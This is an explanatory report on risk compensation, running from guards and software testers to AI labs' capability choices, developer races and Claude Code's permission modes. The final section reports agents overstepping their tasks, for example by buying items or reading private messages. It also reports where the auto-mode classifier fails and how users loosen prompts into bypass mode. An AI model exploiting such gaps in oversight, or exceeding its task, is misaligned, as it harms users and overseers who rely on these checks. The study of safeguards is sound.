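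*Redundancy and Reliability*, a short formal analysis that builds on Sagan's article, shows that shirking alone can make a larger team less reliable. Adding members always reduces each person's effort. The team still becomes more reliable if each 1% reduction in a member's own chance of failure raises the burden of further vigilance by more than 1%. Members then relax only a little, because a small reduction in effort greatly eases their burden. If the burden rises more slowly, the loss of effort outweighs the benefit of the extra member.

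Finally, Ghaffarzadegan let the administrators expand when they felt secure. They opened new risky facilities and hired guards to match, and security stayed near its target. Overcompensation reduced the effect of infiltration, because the administrators used their facilities less when security fell. In longer runs, though, the system eventually expanded until infiltration could overwhelm it, and making the attackers weaker at the start only delayed its collapse.

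Ghaffarzadegan therefore found support for common-mode failure as a cause of backfire and for social shirking as a cause of waste, but not for overcompensation as a cause of backfire. However, he measures security as the strength of the guard force divided by the strength it needs. If the administrators double the number of facilities and the number of guards, this ratio stays the same, but there are twice as many places where an attack could succeed. Overcompensation could then increase the total expected harm without lowering security as the simulation measures it.

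In the simulation, security reached its target despite all three mechanisms when managers' capacity to supervise grew along with the force. Ghaffarzadegan chose the numbers himself, so the results show what would follow from Sagan's ideas under plausible assumptions, but they are little evidence of how real guards behave.

### Programmers and testers

In software, the second line of protection is often a separate team that tests programs before release. Hendrickson (2000), in *Better Testing, Worse Quality?*, argues that strengthening this team can make the software worse. In her story, Chuck, a test manager at a small company, quadruples the test team, trains it and documents its tests. His testers find more bugs in one release than in the previous two combined, but customers complain more than before.

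The programmers had been doing much of the testing themselves. When the test team grew, the programmers assumed it would "find all the bugs" and checked their own work less. One programmer wanted more time to check her work, but her team leader told her they were late and should just get it into testing. The programmers met Hedlund's conditions for compensation because they could see the larger test team, had a deadline to meet and were free to skip their own checks.

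Testers can find more bugs while customers also receive more. Suppose the programmers create 1,000 bugs and find 600 of them. The testers find half of the remaining 400, and 200 reach customers. A better test team could find 80% of those 400, leaving 80. But if the programmers now find only 100 bugs, 900 reach the testers. If the testers have time to find only 600, customers receive 300. The testers have then found three times as many bugs as before, but customers have received 50% more. Bugs reaching customers were expected to fall by 120 but rose by 100, so the offset share is about 1.8.

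Hendrickson calls this a "death spiral" because managers tend to respond to worse software by hiring more testers, which encourages the programmers to check even less. In her story, Chuck breaks the spiral by splitting his team into smaller specialist groups and refusing to assign more testers to a late project. A team leader then tells the programmers to test every component thoroughly, and quality improves. Hendrickson wants companies to prevent bugs earlier, schedule time for programmers' own tests and make clear who is responsible for those tests. She does not recommend abolishing independent testing.

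She based the argument on her own experience, telling InfoQ she had realised that her success as a tester had contributed to worse outcomes for her employer. Her account makes the mechanism plausible, but she gives no figures for programmers' effort or for the bugs that reached customers. A growing company might also ship more bugs because its product has become more complicated, even if its programmers put in as much effort as before.

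### Yahoo without a separate test team

If programmers are careless because testers check their code, removing the testers might make them more careful. Yahoo executives claimed something close to this in *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net* (2015), an article by Tekla Perry for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. By early 2015, Yahoo had stopped letting programmers hand their code to another team for checking. New code went straight to customers, and faults could shut down systems they were using. Amotz Maimon, the company's chief architect, and Jay Rossiter, a senior vice president, said the change led to fewer errors and much faster development.

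Perry's article quotes Rossiter as saying the change "caused a paradigm shift in how engineers thought about problems," which fits Hendrickson's account. But in Perry's summary, *No More QA*, the executives also give a different explanation, that human checkers "add so much human error into the chain" that a company does better without them. If so, removing the checkers would reduce errors even if programmers were no more careful than before.

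Yahoo also made many other changes at the same time. A former tester there recalled that his team used to release software a handful of times a year after slow manual tests. Yahoo then dismissed the testers who could not program, moved the others into the development teams and automated much of the testing. Another Yahoo programmer said that releasing code several times a day required strong automated tests. Smaller and more frequent releases may also make faults easier to trace. TechBeacon's *The future of software testing* points out that testing can continue after a company abolishes the job of tester.

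The article does not define errors or explain how Yahoo counted them. One reader joked that errors had fallen because Yahoo had fired the people who counted them. A test team both prevents failures and records them, so a company that removes its team can record fewer errors while its customers encounter more.

The fashion retailer The Iconic also dropped its separate test team, and its head of development, Oliver Brennan, said a second layer of checking "just makes people lazy", according to Slashdot's *Should Developers Do All Their Own QA?*. But the company replaced that safeguard with another by adding switches that let programmers turn off a faulty feature without releasing new code. Hendrickson's story and the statements from Yahoo and The Iconic are all testimony, with no measurements of how carefully programmers worked before and after the change.

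### Paying people to run unknown programs

There is more data on people's use of security software, but it doesn't settle the main question. In *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues offered to pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to download a program and run it for an hour. They did not explain what the program did, and participants had no way to tell that it was harmless. They repeated the offer for five weeks, raising the payment each week.

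| Payment | People who viewed the offer | People who ran the program | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

More money also attracted more cautious people. Those who received at least 50 cents rated such programs as more dangerous than the others did and were more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows. About 70% of the participants who answered a later survey knew that running unknown programs was dangerous. The researchers also made half of the downloads trigger a Windows warning and ask for full control of the computer, but the warning made no significant difference.

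The experiment shows that many people will trade security for a small reward, as risk compensation assumes. The researchers varied the payment and not the protection, so the experiment does not show that protection made people more willing to make this trade. The researchers also recorded which other programs were running on each computer. Of the 766 participants with security software, 17.6% also had malware, compared with 11.6% of the 199 without security software. Christin and colleagues suggest, citing Peltzman's theory, that people took more risks because they trusted the software to protect them.

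The difference is statistically significant but has other possible explanations. Some people may install security software because their computer is already infected. People who use their computers more may be more likely both to buy protection and to pick up malware. The researchers identified programs only by name and thought some of the "security software" was probably malware in disguise. Everyone in the comparison had agreed to run an unknown program, so they may not resemble other computer users. To measure compensation, researchers would have to give security software to a random half of a group and compare what each half downloads.

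The workers' forum discussions are a more direct hint of misplaced trust. Workers rated the job as legitimate partly because their antivirus software had not flagged the program. But antivirus software generally looks for malware that its makers already know about, so the lack of a warning is weak evidence that a new program is safe.

Part of the danger also falls on other people. Criminals use infected computers to send spam and attack websites, often without much inconvenience to the owner. Because of this moral hazard, someone who accepts a dollar to run a suspicious program may be making a reasonable choice for themselves while harming others.

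### Twice the code and less human review

In the best-documented case from software, the protection is code review. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can examine before it is added to the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer.

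The company reached the goal after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. AI probably caused much of the growth, though not necessarily all of it. When the researchers compared developers who had started using AI tools with colleagues in the same months, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times.

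Across the whole company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

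| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed and commented on more changes in total than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed increased ninefold. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code that no person reviewed probably rose even more.

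The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, did not rise. This is reassuring about the rate of obvious failures, but their total number can still rise if developers make more changes. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times as AI use grew, even though reverts fell as a share of all changes.

Reverts are also a poor measure of care. A developer has to notice a fault before undoing it, and with fewer people reading the code, some faults may go unnoticed for longer. A team may also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues checked for this and found that developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Neither measure covers service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality,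 but they could not rule out that quality had suffered.

The study also does not establish why human review declined. The reviewers may have trusted the automated reviews, which would be social shirking with a machine as the colleague. They may also have lacked time, since each faced about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. That pattern fits a fixed amount of time for careful review. Late in the study, the company also deliberately began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

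Reviewers did not seem to treat AI-written changes more lightly than others. AI-written changes were as likely to receive a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they attracted about 9% more comments. But the company introduced automated review for almost everyone at once, so this comparison cannot show whether automated review made reviewers less careful about all changes. A company could test this by withholding automated review from a random sample of changes and counting the faults people catch in each group.

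The same decline may be happening in the development of AI itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam describes only his own habits, and the drop in comments per line could again result from overload or trust.

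People may also become worse at reviewing code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. A reviewer who learned this way could miss more faults while trying just as hard.

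## A formal model of when safety gains are lost

Seat-belt laws saved many lives with little sign that people drove more dangerously, while Munich taxi drivers had about as many accidents with anti-lock brakes as without them. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) uses a simple economic model to explain why the extra risks people take after a safety improvement sometimes cancel only a little of the gain and sometimes more than all of it. His example is an AI laboratory choosing how powerful a system to deploy, but a driver choosing a speed faces much the same problem. The basic version has only one lab, which knows the risk exactly.

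### One lab and one risk

The lab starts with a given amount of safety work, S, which other people have done. It then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. Trammell calls the safe outcome survival and gives it this probability:

**probability of survival = exp(−C/S)**

More capability lowers the probability and more safety work raises it. If C and S both double, it stays the same.

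The lab's utility is 0 after a catastrophe and C + k if all goes well. At C = 0 the lab deploys nothing dangerous, so k measures how much better the lab considers life without the new AI than a catastrophe. A lab with a large k has a lot to lose. A lab with k = 0 thinks that going without the AI would be as bad as the catastrophe itself. Trammell presumes that k is usually positive. The lab chooses C to maximise

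**expected utility = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)**

Adding a little capability increases C + k at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and reduces the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab keeps adding capability until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its best choice is therefore

**C = S − k**

If S is less than k, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain.

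Suppose k = 1. With S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the probability of survival is exp(−1/2), or 0.61. If safety work doubles to S = 4, the lab triples its capability to C = 3, and the probability falls to exp(−3/4), or 0.47. Had the lab kept C at 1, the probability would have risen to 0.78. The risk of catastrophe therefore rises from 39% to 53% instead of falling to 22%, an offset share of about 1.8.

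Doubling S halves the proportional reduction in the probability of survival from each extra unit of capability, so the lab expands until C + k has doubled from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3. The probability of survival depends on the ratio of C to S, so it falls whenever capability grows proportionally faster than safety work. With k = 0, C would only double, the probability of survival would stay at 0.37 and the offset share would be exactly 1. Safety work would raise the probability of survival only if k were negative, meaning that the lab considered life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

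A lab with more to lose is still more cautious at any level of safety. With S = 4, survival is 0.47 for a lab with k = 1 and 0.37 for a lab with k = 0. But the more cautious lab was holding back more capability, so it has more to add when the danger falls.

The lab is acting rationally. Its expected utility rises from 1.21 to 1.89 because it values the extra capability more than the safety it gives up. People who share the risk but gain less from the AI could easily end up worse off.

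The lab accepts a lower chance of survival in exchange for more capability, and safety work reduces how much survival it gives up for each gain. Trammell compares this to a government that funds better carrot farming, which makes carrots cheaper, so shoppers buy more of them but may not buy any more potatoes. The result does not depend on the exponential formula. If the probability of survival is 1 − C²/S, a lab with k = 0 always settles on a two-thirds chance of survival, however much safety work there is.

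Trammell deliberately leaves out crowding out. The lab in his model does no safety work of its own, so the whole loss comes from added capability. The loss also depends on timing, because if the lab had to fix C before the safety work arrived, the chance of survival would rise. Real developers can adjust, but only after a delay, and the risk is lower in the meantime. The delay also makes compensation hard to notice, since a researcher who sees no reaction in the month after publishing a safety method learns little about how developers will react in the following years.

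### Why safety work backfires at first and helps later

In the basic model, the lab can always gain by adding capability. In practice, extra capability eventually costs more than it brings in, even when safety is no concern. Trammell represents this with an upper limit on C. The table continues the example with k = 1 and adds a limit of 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
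|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

Up to S = 4, each improvement in safety leads the lab to add so much capability that survival falls. At S = 4 the lab reaches the limit, so further safety work cannot change what it deploys, and all of the benefit goes to survival. Even so, survival does not return to its S = 2 level of 0.61 until S reaches 6.

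Flying has gone through both stages. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of accidents by making flying worthwhile. Once people flew widely, further improvements made each flight much safer. Airlines had little reason to offset these improvements by taking more risks, because they had little left to gain. A reckless flight might save passengers a few minutes and a little money.

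A racing driver is much further from that limit, because going slightly faster can decide who wins. Taxi drivers fall somewhere in between, in line with the road evidence. But the version of the model without a limit overstates the offset even for racing. It implies an offset share of at least 1 for anyone with something to lose, whereas the NASCAR estimates were between about 0.2 and 0.4. Engines and tracks also limit a racer's speed, so safety is only one of the constraints.

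Trammell's clearest example of a likely backfire is making heroin safer. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its dangers keep most people away. Trammell expects that if heroin were as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does now. The example is hypothetical, but it suggests looking for large offsets in activities that people would do far more often if they were safe.

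### Whether AI developers are holding back

A commenter on Trammell's post objected that AI developers do not seem to be in this position. If they are already moving about as fast as they can, safety concerns are not slowing them down, so better safety would not speed them up and its benefits would not be lost. The commenter thought developers might continue at full speed until they either succeeded or caused a disaster.

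Suppose a reckless lab in the example above always chooses C = 3, whatever the risk. When S doubles from 2 to 4, its probability of survival rises from 0.22 to 0.47, and the offset share is zero. The careful lab's probability of survival falls from 0.61 to the same 0.47. The reckless lab keeps the whole benefit of the safety work only because it was already taking all the risk it could, so a low offset share can be a sign of a dangerous developer.

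Trammell largely accepted that the objection holds for now, and he revised his introduction to say that he did not find it obvious whether compensation was a big deal for AI. But he replied that this could change. If future systems promise enormous benefits but carry large risks, developers will have much more reason to hold back, and there will be more restraint for safety work to remove.

The commenter also argued that much safety research helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are. When developers are generally cautious, the greatest threat may come from one that underestimates the risk and proceeds, so such research could help even where compensation is strong. Trammell replied that this work is closer to evaluating the danger than to increasing S.

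Since then, the evidence has been mixed. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos to vetted users, which is the kind of restraint Trammell's model requires. But in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A company that asks the whole industry to slow down is probably moving faster than it would like. Developers may therefore restrict who can use a model while still racing to build the next one.

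### When the lab misjudges its protection

In Trammell's model, a lab can offset the whole gain from safety work by taking more risks, even if it does not overestimate how well its protections work. People often attribute risk compensation to such overconfidence. Overconfidence raises the risk further, but it does not always make the lab's response to new safety work worse.

Suppose the lab always believes that twice as much safety work has been done as really has. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, its probability of survival is 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.17 at S = 4, compared with 0.61 and 0.47 for a well-informed lab. The overconfident lab is much less likely to survive at both levels, but doubling the safety work reduces the probability of survival by 22% for both labs.

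The damage is greater when the lab misjudges the improvement itself. If a new safeguard leaves S at 2 but the lab believes S has doubled, the lab raises C from 1 to 3 and survival drops from 0.61 to 0.22. Misjudgment can also help, because if S doubles and the lab does not notice, C stays at 1 and survival rises to 0.78.

### Two protections at once

In Trammell's model, the lab can respond to better safety only by adding capability. A developer that both trains its AI to behave well and uses external safeguards can instead cut back on one when the other improves. The following illustration of that choice is original to this report.

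A developer has safeguards of strength g and chooses how much alignment effort, a, to put in. Each unit of effort costs c. Without any protection, the expected harm to the developer would be L, and each unit of either protection removes about 63% of the harm that remains. The developer minimises the cost of its effort plus the remaining harm:

**c·a + L·exp(−a − g)**

Alignment effort a costs c per unit and reduces harm at a rate equal to the harm that remains, L·exp(−a − g), where g is the level of safeguards. The developer adds effort until that rate falls to c, so the residual harm is c and alignment effort is a = ln(L/c) − g. Each unit of safeguards therefore replaces one unit of alignment effort and leaves the harm unchanged.

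The table uses L = 100 and c = 1. The last column shows what the harm would be if the developer kept its alignment effort at the level it chose without safeguards.

| Safeguards (g) | Alignment effort (a) | Residual harm | Harm if effort had stayed at 4.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

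The offset share is exactly 1 until alignment effort reaches zero, at g = 4.6. Up to that point, the whole benefit of safeguards goes to the developer as lower costs. For example, adding two units of safeguards saves it two units of alignment effort. This is crowding out, since the developer does not use the AI any more heavily. Safeguards reduce harm only beyond that point, because the developer has no alignment effort left to cut. Likewise, a developer with a better-aligned model would cut its safeguards until harm returned to the cost of a unit of safeguards.

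This calculation includes only the harm that the developer bears. If other people suffer four times as much, the total residual harm is 5, and the safeguards do not reduce that either.

This result depends on every unit of alignment effort costing the same. If the cost of another unit instead rises, equaling the amount of effort already made, two units of safeguards reduce the harm from 3.4 to 1.9. The offset share is about one half, because the developer cuts the most expensive effort first and then has less reason to cut the rest.

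The result also fails if alignment pays for itself commercially. Customers want a model that follows instructions and does not delete their files, so a developer would do some alignment work even if the model caused no harm. Suppose the first three units of effort pay for themselves and each further unit costs 1. The developer then never reduces a below 3. It reaches that level at g = 1.6, and all further safeguards reduce harm. At g = 3 the residual harm is 0.25 instead of 1. But this protects only the effort customers will pay for, which may not include preventing rare disasters.

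Safeguards could also lower the cost of alignment work by exposing faults. A monitor that records an agent's harmful attempts, for example, gives researchers cases to study and train against. If two units of safeguards halve the cost of alignment effort to 0.5, residual harm falls to 0.5, even though the developer still reduces its effort from 4.6 to 3.3. That reduction is smaller than it would be if the cost had not changed. For effort to rise, the two units would have to cut the cost by more than 86%.

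Real developers may not weigh costs and benefits in this way. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that the comparison fits a developer that is concerned about risk but in a hurry. It fits a company much less well when regulators, staff or the public are pressuring it, because that company chooses the measures that satisfy its critics. A better monitor might then have no effect on alignment work, or it might displace more important work if the monitor is easier to show to outsiders.

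*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a similar problem when different companies control the two protections. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the system less safe. Appropriate standards for both companies improve both safety and performance, compared with regulating neither or only one.

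### Competition between developers

Competition gives a developer another reason to turn added safety into capability, since a more capable system can take customers from rivals. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues modeled the trade-off between safety and performance in 2022, and Modeling Cooperation turned the model into an interactive web app. In their model, a safety breakthrough makes an AI system of any given performance less risky. Companies respond by building higher-performing systems, and under competition this can cancel the entire safety gain.

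Their model has a performance boundary, which plays the same role as Trammell's limit on C. Companies that ignore safety are already at the boundary and cannot respond to a breakthrough by going further, so their systems become safer. Companies that care somewhat about safety are below it, and small breakthroughs may only lead them to take more risks. Total safety then starts to rise only once alignment is cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states racing to deploy risky technologies, similarly concludes that compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if the rivals are not yet using them.

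The two approaches differ on how likely a backfire is. Trammell expects one in most cases where a developer has something to lose and is far below its limit, although he thinks these conditions often don't hold. In the model of Trager and colleagues, a breakthrough increases total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Trammell's formula also assumes that safety work helps at every level, since doubling S halves C/S however large C is. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether safety methods keep working on far more capable systems. If a method works only on moderately capable systems, a developer has a reason not to move beyond them.

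*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, every firm keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

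In Trammell's model, the lab holds back to protect what it already has. In a crowded race, a firm cannot protect much by holding back, because a rival may cause the catastrophe anyway. As Dziuda put it in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a firm may as well take part and "hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms put enough of the extra resources into safety, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely. If a cheaper safety method frees resources in the same way as a larger budget, it may reduce the risk in a small industry and increase it in a crowded one.

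Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain is lost in a simulated race between three labs. The simulation starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario, not measured. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. In the simulation, however, each lab responds by raising the share of its computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. The offset share is about a quarter, and between 26% and 34% for the larger improvements Gan tests. Under these assumptions, racing labs keep most of the benefit, but their risk remains far above the roughly 5% that labs would face under a common speed limit.

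Better safety can also encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of a safety threshold that rises steadily over time. Reducing the danger of being ahead of the threshold gives the firms more reason to race, as risk compensation would suggest. But a faster-rising threshold gives them more reason to slow down, because a firm that waits for safety to catch up can sooner advance again without risk. The effect of safety research may therefore depend on whether it reduces the danger of being ahead or shortens the wait. Racing can still remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

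There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants in a game where an unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps and a safe choice moved them forward one. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. If people simply compensated for risk, those with a lower maximum should have made more unsafe choices. The planned comparison found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. In a later analysis of 338 participants, the 10% group did not differ significantly from the others after the first round either.

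Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and there were signs that they also chose it more often when they fell behind. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so the findings need confirmation. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect every company in the race. The experiment suggests that a rival's behaviour can matter more to a competitor than the size of the risk. If so, making the technology safer would change competitors' choices less than Trammell's model implies.

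## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could help test whether real users loosen safeguards when they trust a model. Claude Code can ask users for permission before it acts, and Anthropic can count how often they agree, refuse or turn the prompts off.

### How the permission modes work

Before the model runs a command, changes a file or accesses the internet, Claude Code checks whether the action is allowed. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces the permission rules regardless of the model's instructions, so the rules count as an external safeguard. The main permission modes differ in how much the model can do before anyone checks.

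| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Who or what checks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads and searches files | The user answers a prompt for each action |
| Accept edits | Also edits files in the working folder | The user |
| Plan | Explores the project and writes a plan | The user approves the plan before any edits |
| Auto | Also runs whatever the classifier allows | A classifier reviews the riskier actions |
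| Bypass | Almost everything | Almost nothing |

Users can also write allow-rules, which let certain commands run without a prompt. A narrow rule might cover only a code formatter. A rule that allows any Python program is much broader, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that always-allow choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". A correctly configured sandbox can reduce prompts with less danger. Anthropic found that letting actions run automatically inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

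Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) presents it as an answer to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons before deciding. If an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

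Whether auto mode tightens or loosens the safeguards depends on how the user handled permissions before. In March 2026, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. At that rate, it would stop most such actions for a user switching from bypass mode. But a careful user who had been catching 95% of them would let through more than three times as many after switching to auto mode. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

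### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience before auto mode existed. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

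One interpretation is that people stop checking after they see hundreds of sessions go well. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users oversee the agent differently. Users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to watch it and step in.

The rise in interruptions from 5% of turns to 9% among experienced users may not mean that they watch the agent more closely. If their turns last 1.8 times as long, they interrupt at the same rate per minute. Few of the reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting concern danger. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic notes that experienced users may also be doing harder tasks, which need more human input.

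An interruption also comes later than a prompt, which appears before the agent acts. A user who is watching can redirect an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but can't take back an email it has already sent. This matters less if irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its wider business customers as irreversible, though those few may still account for much of the harm.

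If experienced users had replaced permission prompts with other checks, those who give agents the most autonomy should use those checks more. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and compared the autonomy they granted in 11 kinds of work with their use of safeguards. None of the 110 comparisons was significant. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, in 48 of 77 comparisons. The survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, and the comparisons did not include interruptions, but the results still count against the idea that developers who grant more autonomy compensate with other checks.

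Neither study followed the same people before and after they came to trust an agent. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to stay, and they may have been more relaxed from the start. New users began in manual mode because it was the default, so some of the later rise in automatic approval may only reflect people finding the setting they wanted.

### How closely people read the prompts

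Users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% in August, according to Anthropic. The acceptance rate alone proves little, since a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are evidently willing to refuse the model when they read its proposed actions. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which is seldom a reason to refuse a single command.

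Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

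Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, and so would automation complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely because it has worked so far. A tester who has answered 50 harmless prompts is probably tired, but also has reason to expect the next one to be harmless. It may also be that the testers who got through that many prompts were clicking quickly from the start.

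The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so 13.6% may understate how often developers catch a dangerous command on a real project. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much higher figure from an experiment with 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. The session was short, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Human review can evidently work much better than it did in Anthropic's test, at least when the prompts are few and easy to understand.

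Developers describe their own habits similarly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which people probably under-report. Still, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

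Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem more likely to review its actions closely before approving them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not significant. An agent can delete data or read a password while producing code that looks perfect, so reviewing the code afterwards would not reveal the problem.

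*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Nobody knows how many uneventful sessions also ran on automatic approval, so the reports aren't enough to estimate how much it raises the risk.

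If reviewers' attention runs out, asking for permission more often can make people less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request and finds that the safest policy is to ask about fewer actions than possible. The model uses no data on human reviewers, but Anthropic's testers behaved in line with its assumption. Removing prompts for trivial actions might therefore improve safety, even though it looks like a relaxation of safeguards.

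### Auto mode becomes the default

By mid-2026 many users had disabled much of the manual safeguard. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Nearly half of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The share with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

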